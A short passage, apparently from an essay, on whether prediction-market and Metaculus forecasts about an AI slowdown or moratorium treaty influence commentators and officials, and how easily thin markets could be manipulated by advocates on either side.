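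Commentators already use these prices as evidence. Faster, Please!'s *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, published in July 2026, suggests that prediction market prices may point to a slowdown. Its author favours rapid progress and had strongly doubted that governments would do much to delay AI. If these prices can lead a sceptic to reconsider, they may also influence a few officials.

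These forecasts would also be easy to manipulate. An advocate of a moratorium could buy enough shares in a market with nine traders to make a moratorium look likely, and an opponent could do the reverse. On Metaculus, a few dozen determined people could similarly shift the treaty forecast by entering extreme numbers, though they would lose points if they were wrong.
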